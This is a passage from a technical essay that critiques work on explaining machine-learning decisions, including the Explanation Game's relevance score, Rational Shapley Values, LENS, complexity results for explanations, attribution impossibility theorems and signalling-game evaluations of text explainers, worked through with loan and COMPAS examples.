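*The Explanation Game* stipulates the posteriors of 0.9 without explaining why Alice would believe "wealth" so readily, although Bob also reports each surrogate's error. The wealth rule would never be wrong if the bank used wealth alone. If the bank used race alone, the rule would be wrong about rich black applicants and poor white ones, who make up half the cases. Its error is one in four, which fits neither possibility. If Alice knows that the bank considers only wealth and race, she can therefore infer from the rule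 and its error that race plays some part. She is at risk of eclipse only if nobody tells her the error or she doesn't know how to interpret it.

### Can the relevance score be defended?

The best defence of the published ranking is that an explanation should help Alice act well given the facts, not given whatever it has led her to believe. Race was a cause of her refusal, so she would gain 5 by suing. If she is told "race", she still plans to sue and loses nothing. If she is told "wealth", she drops the case and loses 5, even though she has gained 0.4 according to her new beliefs. "Race" is therefore the better explanation, but the relevance score doesn't show this because it uses only her beliefs.

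One possible fix is for Bob to compare the action Alice takes after the explanation with the one she would otherwise have taken, calculating both payoffs from what f does. He can query f, so he can check whether it would have approved a white applicant with the same wealth. But he can't check everything that matters this way, because some of it, such as whether Alice would win in court, does not depend on f alone.

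The relevance score also looks better if Alice has more than two options. Suppose she could hire a specialist lawyer, which would pay 7 if race was the cause and −4 if it was wealth. At her starting beliefs, this is worth 1.5, so she would still choose the ordinary lawsuit, worth 2. After "race", the specialist is worth 5.9 and the ordinary lawsuit 4.4, so her extra confidence is worth 1.5. After "wealth", she still gains only 0.4. Greater confidence is useful when it leads her to a better option, but the relevance score counts it even when no such option exists.

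The score does work for choosing between methods of explanation before anyone knows their results. Relevance averaged over the possible results is exactly R in the formula above, and subtracting the same R∅ from every method does not change their order. The problem arises because Watson and Floridi apply the score to individual explanations after the results are known.

Nobody seems to have published this objection. Watson kept both the relevance score and the bank example in his thesis. He did respond there to the worry that the game demands too much of Alice, suggesting that she could derive her utilities by ranking every combination of action and outcome. But a ranking isn't precise enough to determine her utilities. With the original payoffs, suing is worthwhile if Alice thinks the probability that race was the cause is above 1/6. If winning were worth 0.1 instead of 5, her ranking would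 be the same, but the probability would have to exceed 10/11, and she would not sue even after hearing "race".

### Does anything go?

Simplicity and relevance depend on the recipient, so different people can rank the same explanations differently. Watson and Floridi expect realist philosophers to object that every fact has exactly one correct explanation, and that without a single correct explanation, no one can say which of two rivals is better.

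Watson and Floridi reply that a single true explanation, even if it always existed, would often be useless. The complete formula of an image classifier may be the deepest explanation of its output, but a heat map of the important pixels is more useful to Alice. Explanations can still be judged objectively, because anyone who uses the inputs the players have specified will calculate the same scores. Watson and Floridi call this relationalism rather than relativism. Explanations at different levels of abstraction may not be comparable, but they can complement each other.

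The reply answers the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but it overstates how fully they rank explanations. Watson and Floridi write of a unique ordering of explanations at each level of abstraction. Each score gives such an ordering, but the scores together don't rank the explanations on the Pareto frontier until someone decides how to weigh them against each other.

The relevance score also makes the objection harder to answer than it needs to be, because it depends partly on what the recipient hopes is true. It also depends on what the recipient has to decide, but that is harmless, since a doctor and a patient may need different facts about the same diagnosis. Suppose a bank employee with the same beliefs as Alice is deciding whether to defend the refusal in public, and defending it has a utility of 5 if wealth was the cause and −1 if race was. He would find "wealth" worth 4.4 and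 "race" worth 0. Both he and Alice give the highest score to the explanation they would like to hear. Scoring their actions against what f does would remove this effect while still taking their decisions into account.

### Rational Shapley Values

Watson later turned relevance into an algorithm. *Rational Shapley Values* picks the SHAP reference group that serves the recipient best. For each candidate group, the algorithm calculates her Shapley values φ and then a reward,

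r = E[u(a\*, h) | φ],

where h now stands for a hypothesis rather than Alice's model, and a\* is her best action after seeing φ. It returns the Shapley values for the group with the highest reward. If she can't give exact utilities and probabilities, she can rank the results informally.

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms. The inputs' shares must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline (efficiency). An input that never makes a difference must get nothing (sensitivity), and inputs that always make the same difference must get equal shares (symmetry). If one set of payoffs is a weighted sum of two others, its shares must be the same weighted sum of their shares (linearity). Watson adds a fifth axiom, rationality, which requires that no other reference group give a higher expected reward than the one used. By his theorem, rational Shapley values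 are the only additive attributions that satisfy all five axioms, provided a relevant group exists.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the existing result guarantees a single set of shares for each reference group, but two groups may offer the same reward. If all of Alice's payoffs were 0, for example, every group would tie, and different groups could give her different shares. The proof that the values satisfy the fifth axiom also has a gap. Watson argues that if another group offered a higher reward, someone must have chosen the wrong contrast or the wrong distribution of inputs, so the original group was not relevant. But his definition of a relevant group depends only on the contrast and the distributions, so a relevant group can have a low reward.

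The relevance score is again the source of both the benefit and the problem. One experiment concerns COMPAS, the secret re-arrest score. Watson fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to its violence scores for people arrested in Broward County, and used the forest as the target model. He looked at the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, of whom 94% were African American, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. His reference group was 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but fell in the lower half of predicted risk. The gap between black and white defendants in the share attributed to race was significantly larger when measured against this group than against the whole dataset.

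Watson then considers a 21-year-old black defendant with one prior offence who is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. The payoffs are the same as Alice's: 5 for suing if the tool is biased, −1 for suing if it isn't, and 0 for not suing. The defendant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool is biased. Watson notes that suing is the better choice under both the ordinary and the rational Shapley values, and prefers the rational ones because they give suing a higher expected reward. But either explanation only makes the defendant more certain. Suing already had an expected utility of 2, so the defendant would have sued without one.

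The same formula has a different problem in the diabetes example, where its recommendations don't depend on the Shapley values. Bert won't give up bread and Ernie won't give up meat. For Bert, a low-fat diet has a utility of 5 if his predicted disease progression falls below a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. The utilities for a low-carbohydrate diet are 1 and −6. The low-fat diet is better for him in both cases, so the formula always recommends it. Ernie's utilities are the same with the diets swapped, so the formula always recommends the low-carbohydrate diet to him.

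This happens because the formula gives an outcome the same probability whatever the person does. That assumption is reasonable for a lawsuit about a past decision, but not for a diet meant to change the outcome. If Bert knew that only the low-carbohydrate diet would work, he would be better off choosing it, for a payoff of 1 instead of −1. An explanation could help him learn this, but the reward function cannot account for that benefit.

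The credit experiment is more convincing as an explanation. Watson trained a model on a German dataset and set the approval threshold at a predicted success probability of 0.74. Just below it were 189 applicants with predictions between 0.70 and 0.74. The average prediction was 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values could only explain why these people did slightly better than average, not why the model refused them. Watson compared one of them, whom he calls Ruth, with successful applicants who had similar demographic characteristics. The length of her loan got a share of −0.115 and its size a share of +0.061, on the log-odds scale. She was equally willing to borrow less or repay sooner, so she could conclude from these shares that she should repay sooner. However, this useful advice comes from reading the shares and not from the reward function, which rates the two changes equally because they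 have identical payoffs in her utility table.

Watson anticipates that users might search for the reference group that confirms what they want to believe. He answers that sometimes no group will meet their conditions, that results from very small groups will be unstable and fail statistical tests, and that people will have to state their choices openly, which makes manipulation easier to spot. The first two answers would not have stopped a motivated user in the COMPAS case, where the reference group had 356 members. The method also contributes to the danger because it optimises the relevance score when it searches the candidate groups for the highest reward. With payoffs like the defendant's, it would choose whichever group makes bias look most likely.

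### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, with Floridi among them, take a different approach. Their method, LENS, looks for factors, which are conditions such as "the applicant is rich", and calculates two probabilities for each factor c and outcome y:

- sufficiency: P(f gives y | c holds)
- necessity: P(c holds | f gives y)

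A factor c is sufficient for an outcome y if y nearly always follows from c, and necessary if y rarely occurs without c. The degrees of sufficiency and necessity are the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts y whenever c holds. If the model f has two possible outputs, the Shapley value that SHAP gives an input is the average amount by which knowing that input raises the sufficiency of a set of other inputs.

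The user sets a sufficiency threshold and an order of preference among factors, for instance favoring those that involve fewer conditions or are easier to change. LENS returns each factor that passes the threshold unless a preferable one also passes.

LENS is easy to apply to the biased bank, though Watson and colleagues do not do so. We again assume that the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

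| Outcome | Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rich | 1 | ⅔ |
| Approval | White | 1 | ⅔ |
| Refusal | Poor | ½ | 1 |
| Refusal | Black | ½ | 1 |
| Refusal | Poor and black | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.9 and a preference for fewer conditions, LENS would show Alice that either being rich or being white would have been enough for approval. Its explanation for the refusal would be "poor and black". Race appears in both explanations, so wealth does not obscure it. LENS can also handle two causes at once, because it doesn't require the factors to be mutually exclusive.

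Watson and colleagues compared LENS with three other methods in experiments. On German credit data and spam emails, LENS chose feature sets that were more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size up to nine. This is as expected, because LENS selects for sufficiency and SHAP does not. The comparison with Anchors is fairer because Anchors also looks for sufficient conditions. When the required sufficiency was 0.9, Anchors fell short for 14 of 100 credit applicants and LENS for none. LENS was also compared with DiCE, which generates varied counterfactuals, on a sample of 50 people from census data. LENS usually found smaller changes that would alter the prediction.

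A drawback of LENS is that it checks every combination of features, so it suits data with few inputs. For the spam emails, the researchers reduced each message to about ten components, such as the sender and the subject line. They consider this small number an advantage, since people can't make sense of long explanations.

The sufficient features are not always the necessary ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes when the two sets agree or differ, and proposes a combined criterion that lets the user trade sufficiency against necessity. This criterion identifies important features that a search for only one kind would miss. The paper also reports that many common explanation methods don't reliably identify either kind.

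The clear advantage of replacing the relevance score with LENS is that LENS reports what is true of f, whether or not Alice welcomes it. But her aims affect the result only through the ordering, which can bring the eclipse back. If the ordering puts wealth strictly ahead of race, LENS returns only "rich" as a reason for approval. The necessity it reports would still be 1, because the algorithm also counts the less preferred factors that it leaves off the list. LENS also does not take into account Alice's beliefs or the payoffs of her actions, so it can show that being white would have been enough, but not whether knowing this should change her mind about suing.

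## What can be guaranteed, and how hard a good explanation is to compute

According to *The Explanation Game*, a round almost surely converges on the Pareto frontier, where no score can improve without a loss on another, if three conditions hold:

- Bob's surrogates g and Alice's models h come from families of finite VC dimension.
- The effect of every change Alice can ask about is uniquely identifiable.
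- Alice is rational and consistently updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem.

### Finite VC dimension

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is, as the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. For example, one family consists of the rules "approve if income is at least t", for any amount t. An applicant who earns $30,000 is approved under some values of t and refused under others. If a second applicant earns $40,000, no value of t approves the first and refuses the second. Some combination is impossible for any two applicants, so the VC dimension is 1. The family "approve if income is between s and t" has a VC dimension of 2. It can produce all four combinations for two applicants with different incomes, but with three applicants it can't approve the poorest and richest while refusing the one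 in the middle.

For 20 applicants with different incomes, the threshold family can produce only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of decisions. If a threshold rule matches all 20 of f's decisions, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A decision tree of unlimited size can match any pattern by giving each applicant a separate branch, so a perfect match is no evidence that the tree will match f's decision on the next applicant.

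If the family of surrogates has a finite VC dimension, the errors Bob measures converge on the true errors for all the surrogates at once as he makes more queries. With enough queries, the surrogate with the lowest measured error is close to the best in the family. Bob doesn't need this condition to check a single finished surrogate. He can test it on fresh random inputs, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 of them give him a 95% chance of measuring its error to within 5 percentage points, however complicated the surrogate is.

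### Identifiable effects and a rational recipient

An effect is identifiable if the data and the known causal structure allow only one value for it. The effect of an input on f's output is identifiable, because Bob can change the input and run f again. But suppose f uses income and not education, and Alice asks whether a degree would have got her the loan. In Bob's data, 60% of graduates and 30% of other people earn at least $40,000. Degrees may cause the whole gap, or they may make no difference, if people from rich families are more likely both to get a degree and to earn well. Both explanations fit the data, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right. Watson and Floridi accept that they can't generally give guarantees in such cases without further assumptions.

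The condition can also fail when Alice asks only about inputs to f. In the loan example, two applicants both count as "high income, low savings", but f approves the one with an income of $40,000 and savings of $20,000 and refuses the one with $45,000 and $5,000. So the question "What if my income were high?" has no single answer until Bob specifies how common the different amounts are within each category. Alice learns h from such answers, so the simplicity score is reliable only if the first two conditions both hold.

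The third condition ensures that at least one action has the highest expected utility, so that the relevance score exists, but that action may not be a good one. If Alice starts out certain that her bank would never discriminate, she gives discrimination a probability of 0, and Bayes's theorem keeps it at 0 whatever Bob tells her. Watson and Floridi add that she will tend to choose the right action if her probabilities are well calibrated, but consistent updating alone does not ensure that they are.

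### What the guarantee leaves out

Watson and Floridi support their claim with a short argument rather than a formal proof, and they don't estimate how many queries Bob needs. The result also depends on the variables and model families the players have chosen. If Bob describes handwritten digits only by their closed loops, he may find the best loop-based explanation even though f relies on a horizontal line.

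Even with reliable scores, Bob can miss part of the frontier, because in the game's procedure he fits the surrogate with the lowest error. In the loan example, the frontier contained both the combined rule and the simpler but less accurate "approve everyone". If both belong to the same family, Bob finds only the combined rule. To find "approve everyone", he has to try a more restricted family or penalise complexity.

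Watson and Floridi also say that a round takes polynomial time, but only if every subroutine does. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They single out the choice of variables as the step that may be too slow. A naive search over all subsets of p inputs has 2ᵖ candidates, which is 1,048,576 for 20 inputs, over a billion for 30, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Bob therefore has to narrow the search to variables that might interest Alice.

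Watson and Floridi call this the only step that could be NP-hard, meaning that it would have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But fitting the surrogate can be NP-hard too. Linear rules with p inputs have a VC dimension of only p + 1, yet finding the rule that misclassifies the fewest cases is NP-hard in general. So a family can meet the first condition and still be too hard to search exactly.

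### When the explainer has something to hide

Bob wants to help Alice, but a bank may prefer to conceal why it refused her a loan. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, analysed how quickly a recipient can get a good explanation from an unwilling explainer. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got it on the same salary if she had been a man.

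She asks for an explanation because the refusal conflicts with her beliefs about f. Asher and colleagues call this conflict her conundrum. Her beliefs may be incomplete (she has overlooked an input that matters) or mistaken (she thinks €50,000 is enough). An explanation is a set of counterfactuals within a chosen distance of her case. It is adequate if it corrects her beliefs, and fair if it also exposes every prejudicial factor that affects her. A bank giving a fair explanation must therefore tell her that a man with her salary would have got the loan. The fairness requirement would also stop Watson and Floridi's biased bank from citing only wealth, and it doesn't depend on Alice's utilities.

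In the game, all inputs are yes-or-no. The bank knows how f behaves, but the applicant does not. She can accept an explanation, which ends the game, or make one of three other moves.

| Applicant's move | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Ask for another change | Choose any change it has not mentioned yet and give f's output |
| Ask about a particular change | Give f's output for that change |
| Challenge: claim that certain features settle the outcome | Correct or complete her list |

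The player wins when she finds the whole set of counterfactuals that makes up a fair and adequate explanation. She can always do this eventually, but how long it takes depends on which moves she can make.

If Alice can only ask for another change, the bank can list all the irrelevant ones first, so in the worst case the number of answers she needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With wealth and race as the only inputs, there are three possible changes, and she learns by the third answer at the latest that being white would have been enough. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,575 possible changes. The choice of distance matters a lot, since only 1,350 of these changes alter three inputs or fewer.

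If she can also ask about particular changes, the problem is complete for PLS (polynomial local search), according to Asher and colleagues, who publish only a sketch of the proof. In such problems, it is easy to step to a better solution nearby, but reaching one that has no better neighbour may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them.

Challenges make the game much faster because the number of moves is then proportional to the size of the set she is looking for. If she claims that her salary should be enough, the rules require the bank to name the missing condition.

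This result applies to the number of moves the applicant makes, not to the work the bank does to answer them. It assumes that the bank never lies about f, so a regulator who adopted the challenge rule would need some way to check the answers. The set may also be large if many different changes would reverse the decision, or if the outcome keeps switching as conditions are added. In another of the paper's examples, a salary of €100,000 secures the loan, a fraud conviction loses it, and a successful appeal followed by a medal restores it.

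A counterfactual is an incomplete explanation because it assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same. Asher and colleagues show how to turn one into a minimal list of features that logically guarantees the output. The procedure needs at most a linear number of calls to an NP oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in a single step. No such device exists, so how hard an exact explanation is to compute depends on the kind of model.

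### The price of exact answers

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for high income, 2 for high savings, 2 for a steady job and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with none of these is refused. Three of the questions that Barceló and colleagues study have these answers:

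- The smallest change that reverses the decision involves three inputs. Income, savings and a job give 7 points, while no two inputs give more than 5.
- The smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, is low income. The other inputs add up to only 5 points.
- If income is high and the other inputs can vary, four of the eight possible combinations lead to approval. This is called counting completions.

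A scorecard like this is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. The first two answers are easy to find by sorting the inputs by points and working down from the top. The table shows how hard each question is for three kinds of model, along with the easier task of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
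| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is quick to check. The hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder than either, because even checking a candidate solution is hard. For example, a candidate sufficient reason has to hold for every value of the remaining inputs. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is often harder than finding one.

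Neural networks are the hardest or joint hardest to explain in every row, as most people would expect. But neither of the simpler models is always easier to explain than the other, and finding a shortest sufficient reason can be hard even for a decision tree. Barceló and colleagues also show that counting completions for a perceptron is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, and that the count can be approximated efficiently even if they aren't. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, they prove that finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with 6.

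These are worst-case results for whole classes of models, so a tree with ten leaves need not be hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, but their results give Bob a reason to use a surrogate. If g is a scorecard, he can find its smallest sufficient reasons quickly, which may be infeasible for a neural network f. His answers are exact for g but, as with the income rule, may be wrong for f.

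### Settling for probable reasons

Bob could instead look for features that nearly always lead to the same output. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of inputs δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when those inputs are fixed at the applicant's values and the others are chosen at random. This is close to the sufficiency that LENS calculates. On the scorecard above, low savings lead to refusal in seven of the eight combinations of the other inputs (87.5%), so savings are enough on their own if δ is 0.85, but not if it is 0.9.

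For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. There are many sets to search, and calculating the exact probability for each is also hard. Sampling avoids the exact calculation. If Bob doesn't mind confusing sets whose probabilities differ by less than 0.05, 879 random inputs are enough to classify a set correctly at least two times out of three, and he can repeat the test to be more certain.

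The search is still hard. The full set of d inputs is always relevant and is at most d times as large as the smallest relevant set. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α above 0, even though this is only slightly better than d when α is small. LENS can search exhaustively only because it uses few features. For larger inputs, heuristics may still work well in practice, and Wäldchen and colleagues report that a heuristic they developed found small relevant sets in images better than widely used methods did.

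More recent work examines when exact explanations are feasible to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) applies parameterised complexity, which separates problems that are hard in general from those that become easy when a particular quantity is small. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies models that add up separate terms, such as the explainable boosting machine, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies models that combine many smaller ones.

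Tree ensembles can be difficult to analyze even when each tree is easy to understand. Suppose a logical formula has many conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Each condition gets a small decision tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the model approves an application only if all the trees output 1. Deciding whether the model ever approves anyone then means deciding whether all the conditions can hold together, which is NP-complete. A boosted-tree credit model also combines its trees' outputs, by adding them, although the models that lenders train may be far from this worst case.

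### What attributions leave undetermined

More computing power does not help if the explanation lacks the information Alice needs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for attributions that are complete and linear in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). Completeness here means the Shapley axiom of efficiency. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's rates of change along a path from a baseline to the input.

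In the following example, two models use only income, and the five incomes in the table are equally common. Alice earns $40,000 and needs a score of 60.

| Income | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 46 | 56 | 66 | 92 |
| Model B | 90 | 66 | 56 | 46 | 92 |

Both models have an average score of 70 and give Alice 56, so any complete attribution measured from the average must give income a share of −14 in both. But another $10,000 of income would get her the loan under model A and lower her score under model B, and she can't tell from the shares which model she is dealing with.

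The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* generalises this. If a class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. SHAP may still give the right answer, but its shares don't guarantee one without further knowledge of f. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because they can't bend the way models A and B do. It also doesn't apply to a gradient if Alice is asking about a very small change.

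Anyone who can query f directly can settle Alice's question with a single query at $50,000. The applicant in Asher and colleagues' game can do this whenever she is allowed to ask about a particular change. In the Watson–Floridi game, Alice can ask the same question, but the answer comes from g and is only as accurate as g is at that income. If g is SHAP's own surrogate, she can't ask it, because the surrogate's variables record only whether each input is known. She could instead choose people who earn $50,000 as her reference group, which would make her share −10 under model A and +10 under model B. This works because it amounts to querying f at $50,000.

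Bilodeau and colleagues' result depends on models being flexible, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. For example, if a lender requires both high income and high savings, an applicant who lacks either one is not approved. Each feature therefore seems to deserve full credit for an approval, but the two credits would add up to twice the approval. Giving the pair a single share of credit avoids this, and the paper has a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

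### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

A newer impossibility result concerns training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

- faithful: it reflects the model
- stable: it survives retraining
- complete: it ranks every feature, without ties

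When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on them to different degrees. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

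They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For boosted trees, under further assumptions about how the trees choose features, the favoured feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, one of two equally informative features would seem about 2.8 times as important as the other. However, they wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, since Shapley values have both properties.

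The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, so that rankings flip less than 1% of the time and interchangeable features are reported as ties. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know what the data support, or an auditor assessing a lender's whole training procedure, but less so to Alice, because only one of those models refused her. In the Watson–Floridi game, that model is fixed and the explanation doesn't have to hold for any other, so the impossibility result does not apply. If the lender retrains f before she applies again, though, she may need a new explanation.

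## Explanation as a message from which the recipient must predict the model

Even when nobody can compute a perfect explanation, it is easy to test whether an explanation gives the recipient any information about the target model f. In 2020, Marcos Treviso and André Martins built a game around such a test in another paper called *The Explanation Game*. The game is based on Lewis's signalling games, and its players are a classifier, an explainer and a "layperson".

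### A message of a few words

The classifier is f. It reads a text, such as a film review, and gives it a label, such as "positive". The explainer sees the text, the label and sometimes f's internal calculations, and picks out a few words. The layperson, who is the recipient, gets these words in no particular order and has to guess f's label. The communication success rate is the share of correct guesses:

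CSR = (1/N) × Σₙ [L(mₙ) = f(xₙ)]

Here xₙ is the nth of N texts, mₙ is the message about it, and L(mₙ) is the recipient's guess. The bracket is 1 if the guess matches f's label and 0 otherwise.

The formula does not include the true label. Suppose a reviewer sarcastically calls a film "a great way to waste an evening" and f labels the review positive. If the explainer sends "great" and the recipient guesses "positive", the communication succeeds, even though f and the recipient are both wrong about the review. A guess of "negative" would count as a failure because it doesn't match f's label, despite being correct about the review. This rule is sensible because a good explanation of a mistake should lead the recipient to expect that mistake.

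Treviso and Martins tested the game on five datasets. Their target models were small recurrent networks with under a million trainable parameters each. The recipient was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word in the message, and they trained a new one for each explainer. They kept the recipient simple because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

The gradient explainer sends the words for which a small change in numerical representation most affects the output. The attention explainer uses the weights that f computes to set how much each word contributes to the summary that f classifies. The erasure explainer takes the word with the highest attention weight, blanks it out, runs f again and repeats. The table shows success rates in per cent.

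| Dataset | Words sent | Random words | Gradient | Erasure | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (short film-review excerpts) | 5 | 69.41 | 79.35 | 80.12 | 84.18 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 10 | 67.30 | 86.30 | 92.17 | 93.06 |
| AgNews (world or business news) | 10 | 92.38 | 96.49 | 97.31 | 97.59 |
| Yelp (reviews in five classes) | 10 | 58.27 | 70.54 | 78.72 | 81.00 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 4 | 75.83 | 76.74 | 77.88 | 78.66 |

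Of the three methods, attention ranked first and gradients last on every dataset. But erasure is barely independent of attention, since it uses attention to choose each word. On IMDB, the two methods' messages overlapped by 85% on average. The results are therefore better evidence that gradients perform worst than that attention outperforms erasure.

The random messages show how much of each score the recipient could have achieved without deliberately chosen words. With ten random words, the recipient can tell world news from business news 92% of the time. In SNLI, f classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The recipient sees the whole second sentence as well as the message, so four words chosen by attention score less than three points higher than four random words.

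### Why a longer message can do worse

On IMDB and SNLI, success first rises and then falls as the explainer sends more words, even though a longer message contains everything in the shorter one. It falls because the explainer conveys information about f by choosing which words to send. A message that includes every word would be the same whatever f predicted, so the recipient is just classifying the text.

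Suppose a review says a film is excellent even though it is dull, slow and long. The recipient gives "excellent" a weight of +2 and the other three words −1 each. The target model f uses word order and labels the review positive. If the explainer sends only "excellent", the recipient also guesses "positive". If it sends all four words, the weights add up to −1 and the recipient guesses "negative".

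An empty message contains no information about f, yet on SNLI the recipient still matched f about 74% of the time from the second sentence alone. Adding a single word from the first sentence raised this by at least four percentage points. Treviso and Martins also tried English-to-German translation, where the recipient had to guess the next German word from the ones before it and a few English words. With attention messages, the recipient succeeded 22.0% of the time with no English words, 62.6% with one, 62.8% with three and 62.6% with five.

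However, a short message loses context. One IMDB reviewer called a detective series bland but praised its excellent theme song. The attention explainer sent "wished", "excellent", "remembered", "miscast" and "figuring", and the recipient wrongly predicted that f had labelled the review positive.

### Training the explainer and recipient together

Treviso and Martins then trained a new explainer together with its recipient. The two networks minimised

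−log p(ŷ | m) + λ‖h̃ − h‖²,

where ŷ is f's label, m is the message and λ was set to 1. The first term falls as the recipient gives more probability to f's label. In the second, h is f's internal representation of the text and h̃ is the explainer's prediction of it. This term is meant to keep the explanation faithful, but it acts on the explainer's internal states and does not require it to send the words that f relied on. To discourage private codes, Treviso and Martins banned common function words and usually hid f's label from the explainer during training.

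They also replaced the machine recipient with people. For each of two datasets, two readers saw the messages for 200 texts as shuffled clouds of words and guessed each text's label. The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched f's output.

| Explainer | IMDB, people | IMDB, machine | SNLI, people | SNLI, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 |
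| Attention | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Jointly trained | 96.75 | 98.50 | 58.00 | 93.50 |

On IMDB, the jointly trained explainer worked best for both people and the machine, and its messages averaged 2.7 words, while the other three explainers sent five. On SNLI, it was by far the best for the machine but the worst for people, who said they were unsure about 65% of its messages, compared with 25% of the attention messages.

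The machine recipient had learned during training which words went with which of f's labels, while the readers knew only what the words ordinarily mean. This makes little difference for film reviews, since "great" and "excellent" suggest a positive label to anyone. When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no such words exist, so the explainer and the machine could succeed by using associations that people didn't share. A high score with a trained machine shows that the message contains information about f's output, but not that a person could find it.

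Even the 96.75% on IMDB shows only that people could tell what f had predicted. An explainer that sent "good" for every positive label and "bad" for every negative one would score at least as well without revealing anything about why f predicted that label. The jointly trained explainer came closer to doing this when it was given f's label more often in training. Its success with the machine rose from 93.0% to 99.9%, while the variety of words it used fell.

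With attention messages, the SNLI readers' answers matched f's label 72.00% of the time but the correct label 82.75% of the time. The readers were probably working out the answer for themselves instead of predicting f, a habit that affects many later tests.

### Taking the explanation away

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object that a message sent at test time can give away the answer. In their version, a student learns to imitate a teacher, the target model, and sees explanations during training but not during the test. They compare the student to an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions. If the committee's comments on those decisions are informative, they should help the applicant predict decisions that come without comments. They measure the value of the explanations as the accuracy with which a student trained with them predicts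 the teacher, minus the accuracy of a student trained without them.

The teacher was a BERT language model that classified IMDB reviews. The explanations highlighted 10% of the words in each review. Pruthi and colleagues also tried random highlights and a trivial code, which highlighted the first tenth of the review if the label was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. A student given these coded highlights at test time could score 100%.

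The table shows how often, in per cent, two of the students agreed with the teacher, by number of training reviews. The BERT student learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words. The other student, a recurrent network without attention, learned to predict the highlights as a second task.

| Highlights in training | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 2,000 | Recurrent, 4,000 | Recurrent, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
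| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the trivial code does no better than having no explanations. This is true of this BERT student, which the code harmed, but with 4,000 reviews the recurrent student gained 6.3 points from the code and 7.0 from attention. Most of that gain may have come from having a second task to learn, regardless of what was highlighted. With 8,000 reviews, attention did clearly better than the code. It is therefore safer to compare explanations with random or trivial highlights than with none.

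LIME did not help the BERT student, yet it ranked first on two older measures of how f's output changes when words are deleted. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME has an advantage on those measures because it fits its surrogate to texts with words missing.

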